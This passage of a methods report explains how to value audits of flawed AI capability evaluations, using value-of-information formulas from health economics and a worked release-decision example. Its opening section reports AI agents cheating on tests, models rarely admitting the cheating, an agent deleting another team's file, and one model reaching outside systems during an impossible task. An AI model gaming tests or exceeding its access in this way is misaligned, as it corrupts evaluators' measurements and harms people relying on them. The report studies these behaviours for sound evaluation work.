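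METR considered none of the three figures reliable, but still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A flaw can therefore make a measurement unreliable without changing the decision, if the developer has other evidence.

METR normally counts every cheating attempt as a failure, which is a cautious way to avoid overstating ability. But some models that cheat on a task could also have solved it honestly, so this scoring may be less cautious when the concern is that a dangerous model might look safe.

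Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan measures this in a test of ordinary tasks for AI agents, one of 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from the tracker and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

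| Model | Share of runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With a range this wide, an average over all models would be little use in a register. The developer needs the figure for its own model, and even that gives only a rough limit on the size of the flaw. If a model cheated in 4.1% of the runs in a capability test, and every attempt turned a failure into an undetected pass, its score would be 4.1 points too high. The error would be smaller if reviewers caught some of the attempts. The model could also cheat at quite a different rate on a capability test than on Gray Swan's tasks.

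The developer also can't infer the rate of cheating from how capable the model is. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model analysed attempted to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI treats its rates as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. Asking the model is not a good substitute, since models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

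One of AISI's cases also suggests that cheating can depend on other flaws. AISI had misconfigured a test so that nobody could solve it, and the model tried so persistently to get round the problem that it ran code on an outside service to reach AISI's systems. If impossible tasks encourage cheating, a benchmark with many broken tasks may also have more cheating.

### Mistakes and choices in the statistical analysis

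Even when the tasks and grading are sound, the analysis can change the result. In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its time-horizon estimates depended on its statistical model. The note gives the size, and often the direction, of the effect from each source of doubt, so it is close to a flaw register.

METR had about 230 tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a person. It models the chance that an AI model completes a task of length *t* as

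*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *h* is the time horizon, since the chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β to each AI model's results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, it estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

If a developer had set a capability threshold of 8 hours, a correction would have to cut Opus 4.6's estimate by more than 33% to move the model below it.

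| Source of doubt | Effect on the horizon | Figure for Opus 4.6 | Below 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation mistake | Up to 20% lower, already corrected | 11h59m | No |
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower | Down to 7h47m | Only at the extreme |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for this model | 7h11m | Yes |
| Noisy task lengths | About 30% lower, with 0 to 60% possible | 8h23m, with 4h48m to 11h59m possible | Possibly |

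The regularisation mistake was a penalty on steep slopes that METR had left in the fitting procedure. It made the curves too shallow, which lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March. If the correction was the full 20% for Opus 4.6, the earlier estimate would have been about 15 hours, so the mistake would not have moved the model across the threshold.

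The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The standard curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so a few of them flatten it and raise the estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change had improved its results. Other reasonable curves lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 35%, just enough to cross the threshold.

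Using only the private tasks puts the result clearly below 8 hours, but METR doubts that the lower figure corrects an error. Contamination from the public tasks would be the obvious explanation for the gap, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible for most of the gap. Those were a handful of optimisation tasks, at which Opus 4.6 seems unusually good. The register should therefore list this flaw with a large effect and a fairly low probability. Recording only the 40% would make it look more serious than METR thinks it is.

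Of the sources of doubt, METR is least sure about noise in the task lengths. When METR had no successful human attempt to time, a researcher estimated the length, and about four in five such estimates were within a factor of four of the truth. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more had human times. The longest estimates in a noisy set are likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of models that can complete those tasks.

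METR's general estimate of a 30% reduction would lower Opus 4.6's horizon to 8 hours 23 minutes. Its estimate for that model was a 36% reduction, to 7 hours 38 minutes. A simpler check, in which METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%. The three methods put the model on different sides of the threshold, so the size of this source of doubt needs better evidence more than the other three do.

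These corrections overlap. Restricting the test to private tasks cut the horizon by 40%, and correcting for noise cut it by 36%. When METR made both corrections together, it got 5 hours 20 minutes, compared with the about 4 hours 36 minutes expected if the two effects were independent. With a curve that had the same slope for every model, correcting for noise cut the horizon by only 6%.

Some entries are also choices of convention, which an audit can't settle. In January 2026, METR noted that different conventions for measuring human times could change a time horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, timing top engineers instead of typical professionals would shorten it. Both conventions are defensible, so a developer should choose one when it sets the threshold. The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, which METR thinks is larger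 than any of these effects. Reducing that uncertainty mainly requires more tasks.

### Turning past figures into priors

A prior is the probability given to a flaw, or to a size of flaw, before the audit. The developer needs to specify what the probability refers to. A large public benchmark almost certainly has some contamination, so it is more useful to estimate the probability that contamination has raised the model's score by five points or more than the probability that there is any. A probability distribution over different sizes is best, though one probability and one typical size may be enough for a first ranking.

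If a share *b* of tasks is impossible, and the model would otherwise have passed those tasks as often as the rest, its true score is the reported score divided by 1 − *b*. With the 16.4% from SWE-bench Verified, a score of 80 becomes 95.7, and a score of 42 becomes 50.2. The same flaw lowers the stronger model's score by about 16 points and the weaker model's by about 8, so a developer cannot apply one model's correction in points to another.

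Past revisions of a whole evaluation can suggest how large such effects are. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. It also added 73 new tasks. METR's comparison gives old and new estimates for seven models. The estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by between 7% and 55% for five newer models. These changes also reflect the new tasks and some random variation, so they overstate the effect of correcting flaws alone.

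A developer might estimate the probability of a flaw from the share of comparable evaluations that turned out to have it. When there are few cases, a common rule is to add one to the count with the flaw and one to the count without. If 3 of 20 evaluations had the flaw, the estimate is 4/22, or 18%. If none of 5 had it, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%, which is more sensible than zero.

The count overstates how common flaws are if people investigated only the evaluations that already looked bad. For example, suppose auditors examine 80% of flawed evaluations, because users complain about them, and only 20% of sound ones. If 60% of the audited evaluations are flawed, the rate among all evaluations is 27%. OpenAI's first audit was selective in two ways. The company returned to that benchmark when progress on it had slowed, and then chose the problems that o3 had trouble with.

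A rate from a selected sample can still be right for a new case that went through the same selection. A prior of about 30% is reasonable for a random task in SWE-Bench Pro, but 70 to 87% would be better for a task that OpenAI's filter has flagged. The developer therefore has to record how each suspicion arose. A suspicion from a routine checklist should start at the rate for evaluations in general, and a specific complaint from an engineer who has read the failed answers should start much higher.

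### Asking experts

For many flaws no suitable count exists, so the developer has to rely on the judgement of people who know the evaluation. Health economists gather such judgements through structured expert elicitation, in which experts express what they know as probabilities, following a protocol set in advance. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), written for another ISPOR task force, describes five protocols in common use.

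Experts need a way to put their beliefs into numbers. In one method, each expert divides a set of chips among a row of bins, placing more chips in the bins they think are more likely. If the question is how far strict grading has moved a score, the bins might be "0 to 5 points", "5 to 10" and so on. With 20 chips, each one represents a 5% chance. In another method, the expert names values, such as a size that the effect is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

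The protocols differ mainly in how they combine the answers. In the Sheffield framework, experts answer alone and then meet with a trained facilitator to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would conclude from their views. In a modified Delphi method, experts never meet. They revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others' anonymous answers, and the analyst averages the results after a fixed number of rounds. In the IDEA protocol, experts answer privately, discuss their answers, and then answer privately again.

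Cooke's classical method weights experts by how well they answer "seed" questions, to which the analyst already knows the answers. Experts whose ranges are both accurate and informative get more weight. A developer could take its seed questions from its own completed audits, provided the experts do not know the results. Suppose three experts put the chance of a strict-grading flaw at 4%, 8% and 18%. The plain average is 10%. If their seed answers gave them weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the weighted average would be 6.6%.

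Soares and colleagues warn that experts who see a number first tend to stay too close to it, so the facilitator should not begin by telling them the 59.4%. People also overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily recall, such as last month's grading scandal, and of outcomes they want. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date should perhaps not be the only person estimating a flaw that would delay the launch.

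Collecting expert opinion in a structured way does not guarantee good records. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, which appraises treatments for the health service in England. Of these, 23 used some form of expert opinion, but only four appraisals gave specific details of how the companies had obtained it. A developer should keep each expert's answer and reasons, because an average estimate of 10% does not show whether the experts agreed.

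### The register for the running example

The invented developer has a reported score of 42, a threshold of 50 and the following register:

| Suspected flaw | Probability | True score if this is the only flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Strict grading | 10% | 54 (12 higher) |
| Contamination | 50% | 32 (10 lower) |
| Weak elicitation | 10% | 52 (10 higher) |
| Crashed runs | 60% | 45 (3 higher) |

In this example, each flaw is either present at the stated size or absent, the flaws are independent, and their effects add up. The example leaves out sampling error and unlisted flaws. Under the earlier formulas, the strict-grading entry corresponds to a test where about 22% of tasks are impossible, and the crashed-runs entry to one where about 7% of runs crashed.

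Multiplying each effect by its probability and adding the results gives an average correction of −1, so the expected true score is 41. The developer needs something else, however, which is the chance that the true score is above 50. This can happen in two ways:

- There is no contamination, and at least one of strict grading and weak elicitation is present. The probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 9.5%.
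- There is contamination, and both strict grading and weak elicitation are present. The probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%.

The total probability is 10%, whether or not runs crashed. This is slightly above the break-even probability of 9.1%, so on present evidence the developer should choose heightened safeguards, even though the expected score is nine points below the threshold.

The answer would change if the flaws were related. Suppose strict grading were still 10% likely overall but occurred only alongside contamination, perhaps because both came from reusing an old public benchmark. Contamination would then always offset most of the effect of strict grading, so strict grading alone could not lift the score above 50. The chance of being above the threshold would fall to 6%, and standard safeguards would be the better choice, even though every probability and size in the table would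 be the same.

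## Ranking flaws by the most that an audit could be worth

On present evidence, the developer in the running example should choose heightened safeguards. The developer can then work out the most an audit of each flaw could be worth. This figure doesn't depend on how the audit would work, so the developer can use it to rule out some audits before anyone has designed them.

### The formulas for EVPI and EVPPI

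The standard formulas come from the second report of the ISPOR task force. Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, define the expected value of perfect information as

EVPI = E[max U(*d*, θ)] − max E[U(*d*, θ)].

Here *d* is a decision option, such as standard or heightened safeguards, and θ stands for everything uncertain, such as which flaws are present. U(*d*, θ) is the payoff from option *d* if θ is the truth. E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities, and max means the highest value among the options.

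The two terms differ only in whether choosing or averaging comes first. In the earlier example of three treatments, the first term is 15 because the payer picks the best treatment in each row before the analyst averages. The second is 13 because the analyst averages first and the payer then picks a single treatment for all rows.

The expected value of partial perfect information is

EVPPI(θᵢ) = E[max E[U(*d*, θ) | θᵢ]] − max E[U(*d*, θ)].

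Here θᵢ is the unknown, or group of unknowns, that someone might investigate, and the vertical bar means "given". The inner average covers the other unknowns, which remain uncertain once the decision-maker knows θᵢ. The decision-maker picks the option with the best inner average. The outer average covers the values θᵢ might have. If learning θᵢ would change the probabilities of the other unknowns, the inner average has to use the revised probabilities.

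The running example uses losses instead of payoffs. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* treats a loss as a negative payoff, so the method is the same. The developer picks the option with the lowest expected loss, and the value of information is how much the information reduces that expected loss.

### Why EVPPI is a ceiling

An audit that is informative only about one flaw can't be worth more than the EVPPI for that flaw. Suppose one developer knows for certain whether the flaw is present, and another has only an audit report that is right 80% of the time. The first developer could imitate the report by taking the truth and reversing it at random 20% of the time. Acting on the result would do as well, on average, as acting on the report, and the first developer can usually do better by using the truth directly.

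The developer can therefore rule out an audit that costs more than the EVPPI, but one that costs less may still not be worthwhile. Rothery and colleagues call a value above the cost a "necessary, but not sufficient" condition for worthwhile research. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies the same reasoning to clinical trials. If even perfect information would not justify continuing, the researchers can stop the trial without the much harder calculation of what the next batch of patients would reveal.

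The comparison is fair only if the value and the cost cover the same things. If one audit would inform three release decisions, the developer should add up the EVPPI for all three before comparing it with the cost. If an audit would also reveal something about a second flaw, the ceiling should cover both flaws.

### The running example, state by state

Four flaws, each present or absent, give 16 possible states, few enough for the developer to list. Crashed runs never move the true score across 50, so the developer can leave out that flaw and list only eight rows.

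| Flaws present (apart from crashed runs) | Probability | True score without and with crashed runs | Above 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 42 or 45 | No |
| Strict grading | 4.5% | 54 or 57 | Yes |
| Weak elicitation | 4.5% | 52 or 55 | Yes |
| Strict grading and weak elicitation | 0.5% | 64 or 67 | Yes |
| Contamination | 40.5% | 32 or 35 | No |
| Contamination and strict grading | 4.5% | 44 or 47 | No |
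| Contamination and weak elicitation | 4.5% | 42 or 45 | No |
| All three | 0.5% | 54 or 57 | Yes |

The four rows above 50 have a total probability of 10%. Standard safeguards would lose $100 million in those rows, an expected loss of $10 million. Heightened safeguards would lose $10 million in the other rows, an expected loss of $9 million, so the developer chooses them. A developer who knew the true row would lose nothing, so the EVPI is $9 million, and no programme of audits could be worth more than that for this decision. All of that value comes from the 90% chance that the developer is paying for safeguards the model does not need.

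To find each EVPPI, the developer works out the best option after each possible finding.

| Finding | Chance of finding | Chance the model is above 50 | Best option | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination present | 50% | 1% | Standard | 1 |
| Contamination absent | 50% | 19% | Heightened | 8.1 |
| Strict grading present | 10% | 55% | Heightened | 4.5 |
| Strict grading absent | 90% | 5% | Standard | 5 |
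| Weak elicitation present | 10% | 55% | Heightened | 4.5 |
| Weak elicitation absent | 90% | 5% | Standard | 5 |
| Crashed runs present | 60% | 10% | Heightened | 9 |
| Crashed runs absent | 40% | 10% | Heightened | 9 |

For contamination, the average loss after the finding is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.55, so the EVPPI is 9 − 4.55 = 4.45. For strict grading, the average loss is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.95, so the EVPPI is 4.05. Weak elicitation has the same probability as strict grading and pushes the score over 50 in matching cases, so its EVPPI is also 4.05. For crashed runs, the loss is 9 whatever the finding, so the EVPPI is 0.

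*Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* writes EVPPI as the expected gain from switching to a better option, which makes these figures easier to interpret. The developer starts with heightened safeguards, so a finding has value only if it lowers the chance of being above 50 enough to justify switching to standard safeguards. The audit has a 50% chance of confirming contamination, which would justify the switch. Heightened safeguards would then have an expected loss of 9.9 and standard ones a loss of 1, so switching would reduce the expected loss by 8.9. Multiplying this by the 50% chance gives an EVPPI of 4.45.

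An audit of strict grading has value when it finds nothing wrong. If the grading is sound, the model's chance of being above 50 falls to 5%, and switching to standard safeguards saves 4.5. There is a 90% chance that the grading is sound, so the expected saving is 4.05. Confirming the flaw would make the model look much more dangerous, but it wouldn't change the decision, because the developer has already chosen heightened safeguards.

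Crashed runs are the most likely flaw but the least worth auditing. Their effect would have to exceed 6 points to move any state across the threshold, and the first to cross would be the one at 44. An engineer might still want to fix the crashes for reasons unrelated to this release decision.

The figures also depend on how the flaws are related. Suppose strict grading is still 10% likely overall but occurs only alongside contamination. The chance that the true score is above 50 is then 6%. Before any audit, the developer would choose standard safeguards, with an expected loss of 6. The EVPPI falls from 4.45 to 0.5 for contamination and from 4.05 to 0.1 for strict grading. It rises to 5.6 for weak elicitation, because the true score can now exceed 50 only if elicitation was weak. Weak elicitation therefore replaces contamination as the best candidate for an audit.

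### Why the values do not add up

In the original example, the EVPPIs for strict grading and contamination add up to 8.5, but learning about both flaws is worth only 4.5, barely more than learning about contamination alone.

If the developer learns about both flaws, only one of the four possible findings, contamination with sound grading, would justify switching to standard safeguards. This finding has a probability of 45%. The model is then certain to be below 50, so switching saves the full 10, and learning about both flaws is worth 45% of 10, or 4.5. A developer who knew only about contamination would already switch in all those cases. Learning about the grading as well helps only if both flaws are present, which has a probability of 5%. The developer would then keep heightened safeguards, with an expected loss of 9, instead of switching, with an expected loss of 10. The extra value is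 5% of 1, or 0.05.

| What the developer learns about | Sum of separate EVPPIs | EVPPI as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination and strict grading | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Contamination and weak elicitation | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Strict grading and weak elicitation | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| All three | 12.55 | 9 |

Contamination has the highest EVPPI of any single flaw, but the most valuable pair to audit is strict grading and weak elicitation. There is an 81% chance that neither is present, in which case the model cannot be above 50 and switching saves 10. A developer who picked the top two flaws from the single-flaw ranking could therefore choose a pair worth 4.5 over one worth 8.1.

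Auditing a group of flaws can also be worth more than the total from auditing each one alone. Suppose that an evaluation has only two suspected flaws, each 5% likely and each lowering the score by 5 points, and that the model again scores 42. The model is above 50 only if both flaws are present, which has a probability of 0.25%, so the developer chooses standard safeguards. Confirming one flaw would raise that probability to only 5%, still below the break-even point, so each flaw has an EVPPI of 0. Learning about both would let the developer avoid a loss of 100 in the 0.25% of cases where both are present, which is worth 0.25, or $250,000. A developer who discarded every flaw with an EVPPI of 0 would never consider that audit.

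*Informational Substitutes* (2017) develops a general theory of this behaviour. It distinguishes substitutes, which are worth less together than separately, from complements, which are worth more. Contamination and strict grading are substitutes in the running example, but they could be complements in a decision with different losses.

Health economists see the same thing in larger models. *Calculating Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information via Monte Carlo Sampling Algorithms* (Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2007) compared two drugs in a model with 19 uncertain quantities. Two of these were how much each drug improved a patient's quality of life. Learning one was worth 46% of the EVPI and learning the other 24%, but learning both was worth 57%, less than the sum of 70%. The documentation for BCEA, a software package for such analyses, includes a similar warning next to its tool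 for ranking unknowns one at a time.

If one study would reveal several flaws, the developer should therefore calculate a single EVPPI for the group. For example, an auditor who reads transcripts of failed tasks may see both correct answers that the grader rejected and attempts that failed because the model lacked a tool. If reading them settled both questions, the audit would be worth at most 8.1. An analyst who considered only strict grading would use a ceiling of 4.05 and wrongly reject the audit if it cost 6.

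The difference can be just as large in medicine. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) used a version of the same drug model. Perfect information about how many patients respond to each drug, which a trial might provide, was worth about £248 per patient. If the trial also measured quality of life, the most it could be worth rose to about £841. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Accelerated Value of Information*, a free web tool, lets users select the unknowns a study would inform and calculates the value of perfect information about them together.

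### When a rule fixes the decision

So far the developer has been free to choose whichever option has the lower expected loss. Suppose instead that its policy requires it to correct the score for every confirmed flaw, but not for unconfirmed ones. If the corrected score is above 50, the developer must use heightened safeguards, and otherwise standard ones.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) draws a similar contrast in a case study on the value of information. One decision-maker balances public health risks against the cost of reducing them, while the other acts whenever the expected risk exceeds a target level.

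Under the fixed rule, the reported score of 42 leads to standard safeguards, with an expected loss of 10. The values of the audits also change.

| | Free choice | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting option | Heightened | Standard |
| Starting expected loss | 9 | 10 |
| Value of learning about contamination | 4.45 | 0 |
| Value of learning about strict grading | 4.05 | 5.05 |
| Value of learning about weak elicitation | 4.05 | 5.05 |
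| Value of learning about crashed runs | 0 | 0 |
| Value of learning about contamination once strict grading is confirmed | 0 | −0.5 |

Under the fixed rule, auditing contamination falls from first place to no value, because the rule requires standard safeguards whether contamination is present (a corrected score of 32) or absent (42). Confirming strict grading would raise the corrected score to 54 and trigger heightened safeguards, so that audit is now useful if it finds the flaw. After an audit of strict grading, the expected loss is 4.95 under either way of deciding. The audit is worth 1 more under the fixed rule only because the rule's choice without an audit is worse.

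The last row of the table has a negative value. Once the developer has confirmed strict grading, the corrected score is 54 and the model has a 55% chance of being above 50. The rule requires heightened safeguards, with an expected loss of 4.5. Now suppose an audit settles whether there is contamination:

- If there is none, the corrected score stays at 54. The model is certainly above the threshold, and heightened safeguards lose nothing.
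- If there is contamination, the corrected score falls to 44 and the rule requires standard safeguards. But there is still a 10% chance that elicitation was weak, in which case the true score is 54. The expected loss is 10.

The two findings are equally likely, so the average loss after the audit is 5. This is 0.5 more than before, even if the audit is free and perfectly accurate.

A decision-maker who was free to choose and learned of the contamination would see that a 10% chance is still above the break-even probability. They would keep heightened safeguards, at an expected loss of 9, so the audit would be worth 0. Someone who is free to choose can always ignore a finding and keep the original option. The best option after each finding is therefore at least as good as the original, so the audit cannot make the expected outcome worse. A decision-maker bound by the fixed rule cannot ignore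 the finding, and may have to replace a good choice with a worse one when a true correction moves the score in the wrong direction given everything still unknown.

Under a fixed rule, EVPPI is also no longer an upper limit on what an audit is worth. A contamination audit so poor that it never confirmed anything would be worth 0, which is more than the −0.5 from a perfect one. A developer bound by such a rule should calculate each audit's value from the decisions the rule would require, and may need to investigate some flaws together. Once strict grading is confirmed, learning about both contamination and weak elicitation would be worth 4.5, because the corrected score would then always be on the correct side of 50.

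In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) studies decision-makers who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. One cautious rule is to judge each option by its lowest expected payoff under any probabilities the evidence allows. The value of information under this rule can differ from its value under any single set of probabilities, so Iskandar recommends fixing the decision rule before seeing the results. Complete information never has negative value under this rule, but Iskandar cites earlier work by Wakker showing that people with some other preferences would rather avoid information.

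A developer may still prefer a fixed rule, because it is harder to manipulate before a launch than an estimated probability. The developer could keep most of that protection against manipulation by fixing the break-even probability in advance instead of the score. Findings would then change the safeguards only if they changed which option was better.

### A formula for two options

Listing states is impractical when a flaw can have any size within a range. If there are only two options, and the difference in value between them has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, a short formula gives the EVPI. Let *m* be the mean of the difference and *s* its standard deviation. Then

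EVPI = *s*[φ(*z*) − *z*Φ(−*z*)], where *z* = |*m*|/*s*.

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(−*z*) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of −*z*, which is also the probability that the option that looks better is actually worse. The formula comes from the unit normal loss integral, which *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) traces to Raiffa and Schlaifer.

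| *z* | Chance that the preferred option is worse | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.198 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.029 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |

The bracket falls much faster than the chance of error, because as *z* rises, mistakes become both rarer and smaller.

For example, suppose that harm rises steadily with ability, so that standard safeguards are $2 million worse than heightened ones for each point the true score is above 50, and $2 million better for each point below. If the developer's estimate of the true score has a mean of 41 and a standard deviation of 9, then *m* and *s* are both $18 million, *z* is 1 and the EVPI is $18 million × 0.083, or about $1.5 million. If the standard deviation were half as large, *s* would be $9 million, *z* would be 2 and the EVPI would be about $76,000, roughly a twentieth as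 much.

The same formula gives the EVPPI of a single unknown if *s* measures only how far learning that unknown would move the expected difference. Suppose the standard deviation of 9 points comes from two independent sources, grading (7.2 points) and elicitation (5.4 points). Their EVPPIs are about $0.73 million and $0.21 million. The sum is well below the EVPI of $1.5 million, so the two sources are complements.

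The normal formula fits best when the difference between the options is the sum of many small effects, or an average over a large sample. It does not fit the running example, where standard safeguards are either 100 worse than heightened ones or 10 better. The mean difference is 1 and the standard deviation is 33, so the formula gives an EVPI of 12.7 instead of the correct 9. The formula also fits poorly when a flaw is probably absent but would have a large effect.

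The formula also covers only two options. Lee and colleagues extend it to three and apply it to a trial of single, double and triple inhalers for a lung disease. They put the EVPI at $1,019 per patient, close to the $976 they obtained by repeatedly resampling the trial data. Applied to their figures for the single and triple inhalers alone, the two-option formula gives only about $820. The double inhaler looked worst on average, but the chance that it was the best made information more valuable.

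### Computing the values in larger models

A register with 20 flaws that are each present or absent has more than a million possible states, and realistic flaws also vary in size. Analysts then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many possible states at random and averages the results. Rothery and colleagues give this procedure for EVPI:

1. Draw a value for every unknown from its distribution.
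2. Calculate the payoff of each option for that draw.
3. Repeat this many times, for instance 10,000.
4. Average the payoffs of each option over all the draws, and keep the highest average.
5. Take the highest payoff in each draw, and average those.
6. Subtract the result of step 4 from the result of step 5.

In the running example, about 1,000 of 10,000 draws would be above the threshold. The average losses would be close to 10 for standard safeguards and 9 for heightened ones. The best option in each draw loses nothing, so the EVPI is about 9.

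EVPPI is harder to compute because the developer would know one flaw but still be uncertain about the others. The direct method uses two nested loops. In the outer loop, the analyst draws a value for the flaw of interest. Holding that value constant, the analyst draws the other unknowns many times in the inner loop, averages the payoff of each option and records the highest average. The analyst then averages these highest averages over the outer loop. With 1,000 draws in each loop, this takes a million runs of the model.

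Too few inner draws make information look more valuable than it is. An average over a small sample is partly luck, and choosing the better of two such averages tends to favor the luckier one. The bias can be severe in the running example. The table gives the expected result with 10 inner draws, assuming the rest of the calculation is exact.

| Flaw | True EVPPI | Expected estimate with 10 inner draws |
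|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 4.45 | 5.1 |
| Strict grading | 4.05 | 5.4 |
| Weak elicitation | 4.05 | 5.4 |
| Crashed runs | 0 | 3.5 |

Contamination drops from first place to third, and a flaw with no bearing on the decision appears to be worth $3.5 million. About a third of the time, ten draws will contain no case above the threshold, so standard safeguards will appear to cost nothing. With 1,000 inner draws, the estimate for crashed runs would be about 0.1. More outer draws would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

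Strong and colleagues measured the same trade-off in their drug model with 10,000 runs. With 10 inner draws for each of 1,000 outer ones, the bias was about £131 on a true value of £248. With 1,000 inner draws for each of 10 outer ones, the bias fell to about £1, but the standard error, a measure of random variation in the estimate, was £140.

Brennan and colleagues found in their examples that the inner loop needed more draws than the outer one, and suggested that 500 inner and 100 outer draws were enough to get the order of magnitude right. Goda (2016), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, derives the opposite advice for very large simulations. If the two loops have equal numbers of draws, halving the error takes about 16 times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Goda also offers an unbiased method,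 which starts from a rough estimate and adds corrections from larger and larger samples. It chooses the size of each sample at random and weights the results so that the errors cancel on average. An analyst who uses ordinary nested loops can increase the inner draws until the ranking stops changing.

Some analysts avoid the inner loop by setting all the other unknowns to their average values. Rothery and colleagues allow this only if the payoffs are a sum of the other unknowns, or of their products, and those unknowns are suitably independent. A capability threshold violates this condition because the loss jumps when the score passes 50. In the running example, this shortcut would give strict grading a value of 9 and contamination a value of 0.

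Strong and colleagues' regression method avoids the inner loop without this restriction. It reuses the draws from the EVPI calculation, each of which gives a value for the unknown of interest and a difference in payoff between the options. The differences are noisy because the other unknowns vary too, so the analyst plots them against the unknown of interest and fits a smooth curve. The curve estimates the average difference for each value of that unknown, which the inner loop would otherwise compute. The analyst then picks the better option at each point on the curve and averages the gains.

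If a flaw is simply present or absent, the analyst can sort the draws into those with the flaw and those without it, then average the losses in each group, without needing a curve. Of 10,000 draws from the running example, about 1,000 would have strict grading. Heightened safeguards would have the lower average loss in that group, about 4.5, while standard safeguards would have the lower average loss in the other 9,000, about 5.

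*A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information* (Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio, 2015) describes a similar method for one unknown that varies in size. The analyst sorts the draws by size, divides them into groups and picks the best option for each group. The number of groups affects the result, because a single group gives an EVPPI of zero and very small groups give a figure close to the whole EVPI. The review concludes that regression is the most suitable method overall.

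In the drug model, regression on 10,000 draws was about as accurate as 10 million runs of the nested simulation. One version, which adds together a smooth curve for each unknown, took about a second. It works poorly for groups of many unknowns whose effects depend on one another, as the effects of flaws do near a threshold. For such groups, Strong and colleagues recommend a more flexible version, a Gaussian process, which took about three minutes. Both versions assume that the average payoff changes smoothly. This is reasonable for one flaw, because uncertainty about the others smooths out the jump at 50. It is less safe for a group that includes almost every flaw in the register, so the analyst should check a few of those results against a nested simulation.

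## Working out what a particular audit is worth after its cost

In the running example, knowing for certain whether the grading was too strict would be worth $4.05 million. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a real audit, which can be wrong. Subtracting the audit's cost from the EVSI gives the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS).

### The formulas for EVSI and ENBS

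Rothery and colleagues define EVSI as

EVSI = E[max E[U(*d*, θ) | *X*]] − max E[U(*d*, θ)].

Here *X* is the result of the study, which for an audit is the auditor's report. The formula is the one for EVPPI, except that the decision-maker learns *X* instead of the truth about a flaw. The net benefit is then

ENBS = EVSI × (number of decisions informed) − cost of the audit.

A developer can work through both formulas before commissioning anything:

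1. List the reports the audit could return, with the chance of each.
2. For each report, update the probability of the flaw, and from that the probability that the model is above the threshold.
3. Pick the release option with the lowest expected loss after each report.
4. Average those losses, weighting each by the chance of its report.
5. Subtract the average from today's expected loss, which gives the EVSI.
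6. Multiply by the number of decisions the audit would inform, and subtract its full cost.

### The strict-grading audit

An audit's sensitivity is the chance that it finds a flaw that is present, and its specificity is the chance that it clears an evaluation that doesn't have the flaw. Suppose the strict-grading audit has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

Of 1,000 evaluations like this one, 100 would have strict grading. The audit would find the flaw in 80 of them and miss it in 20. Of the 900 with sound grading, it would clear 810 and wrongly flag 90. It would therefore flag 170 evaluations, 80 of which have the flaw, and clear 830, 20 of which have it.

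| Report | Chance of report | Chance of strict grading | Chance the model is above 50 | Best option | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw found | 17% | 47.1% | 28.5% | Heightened | 7.147 |
| No flaw found | 83% | 2.4% | 6.2% | Standard | 6.205 |

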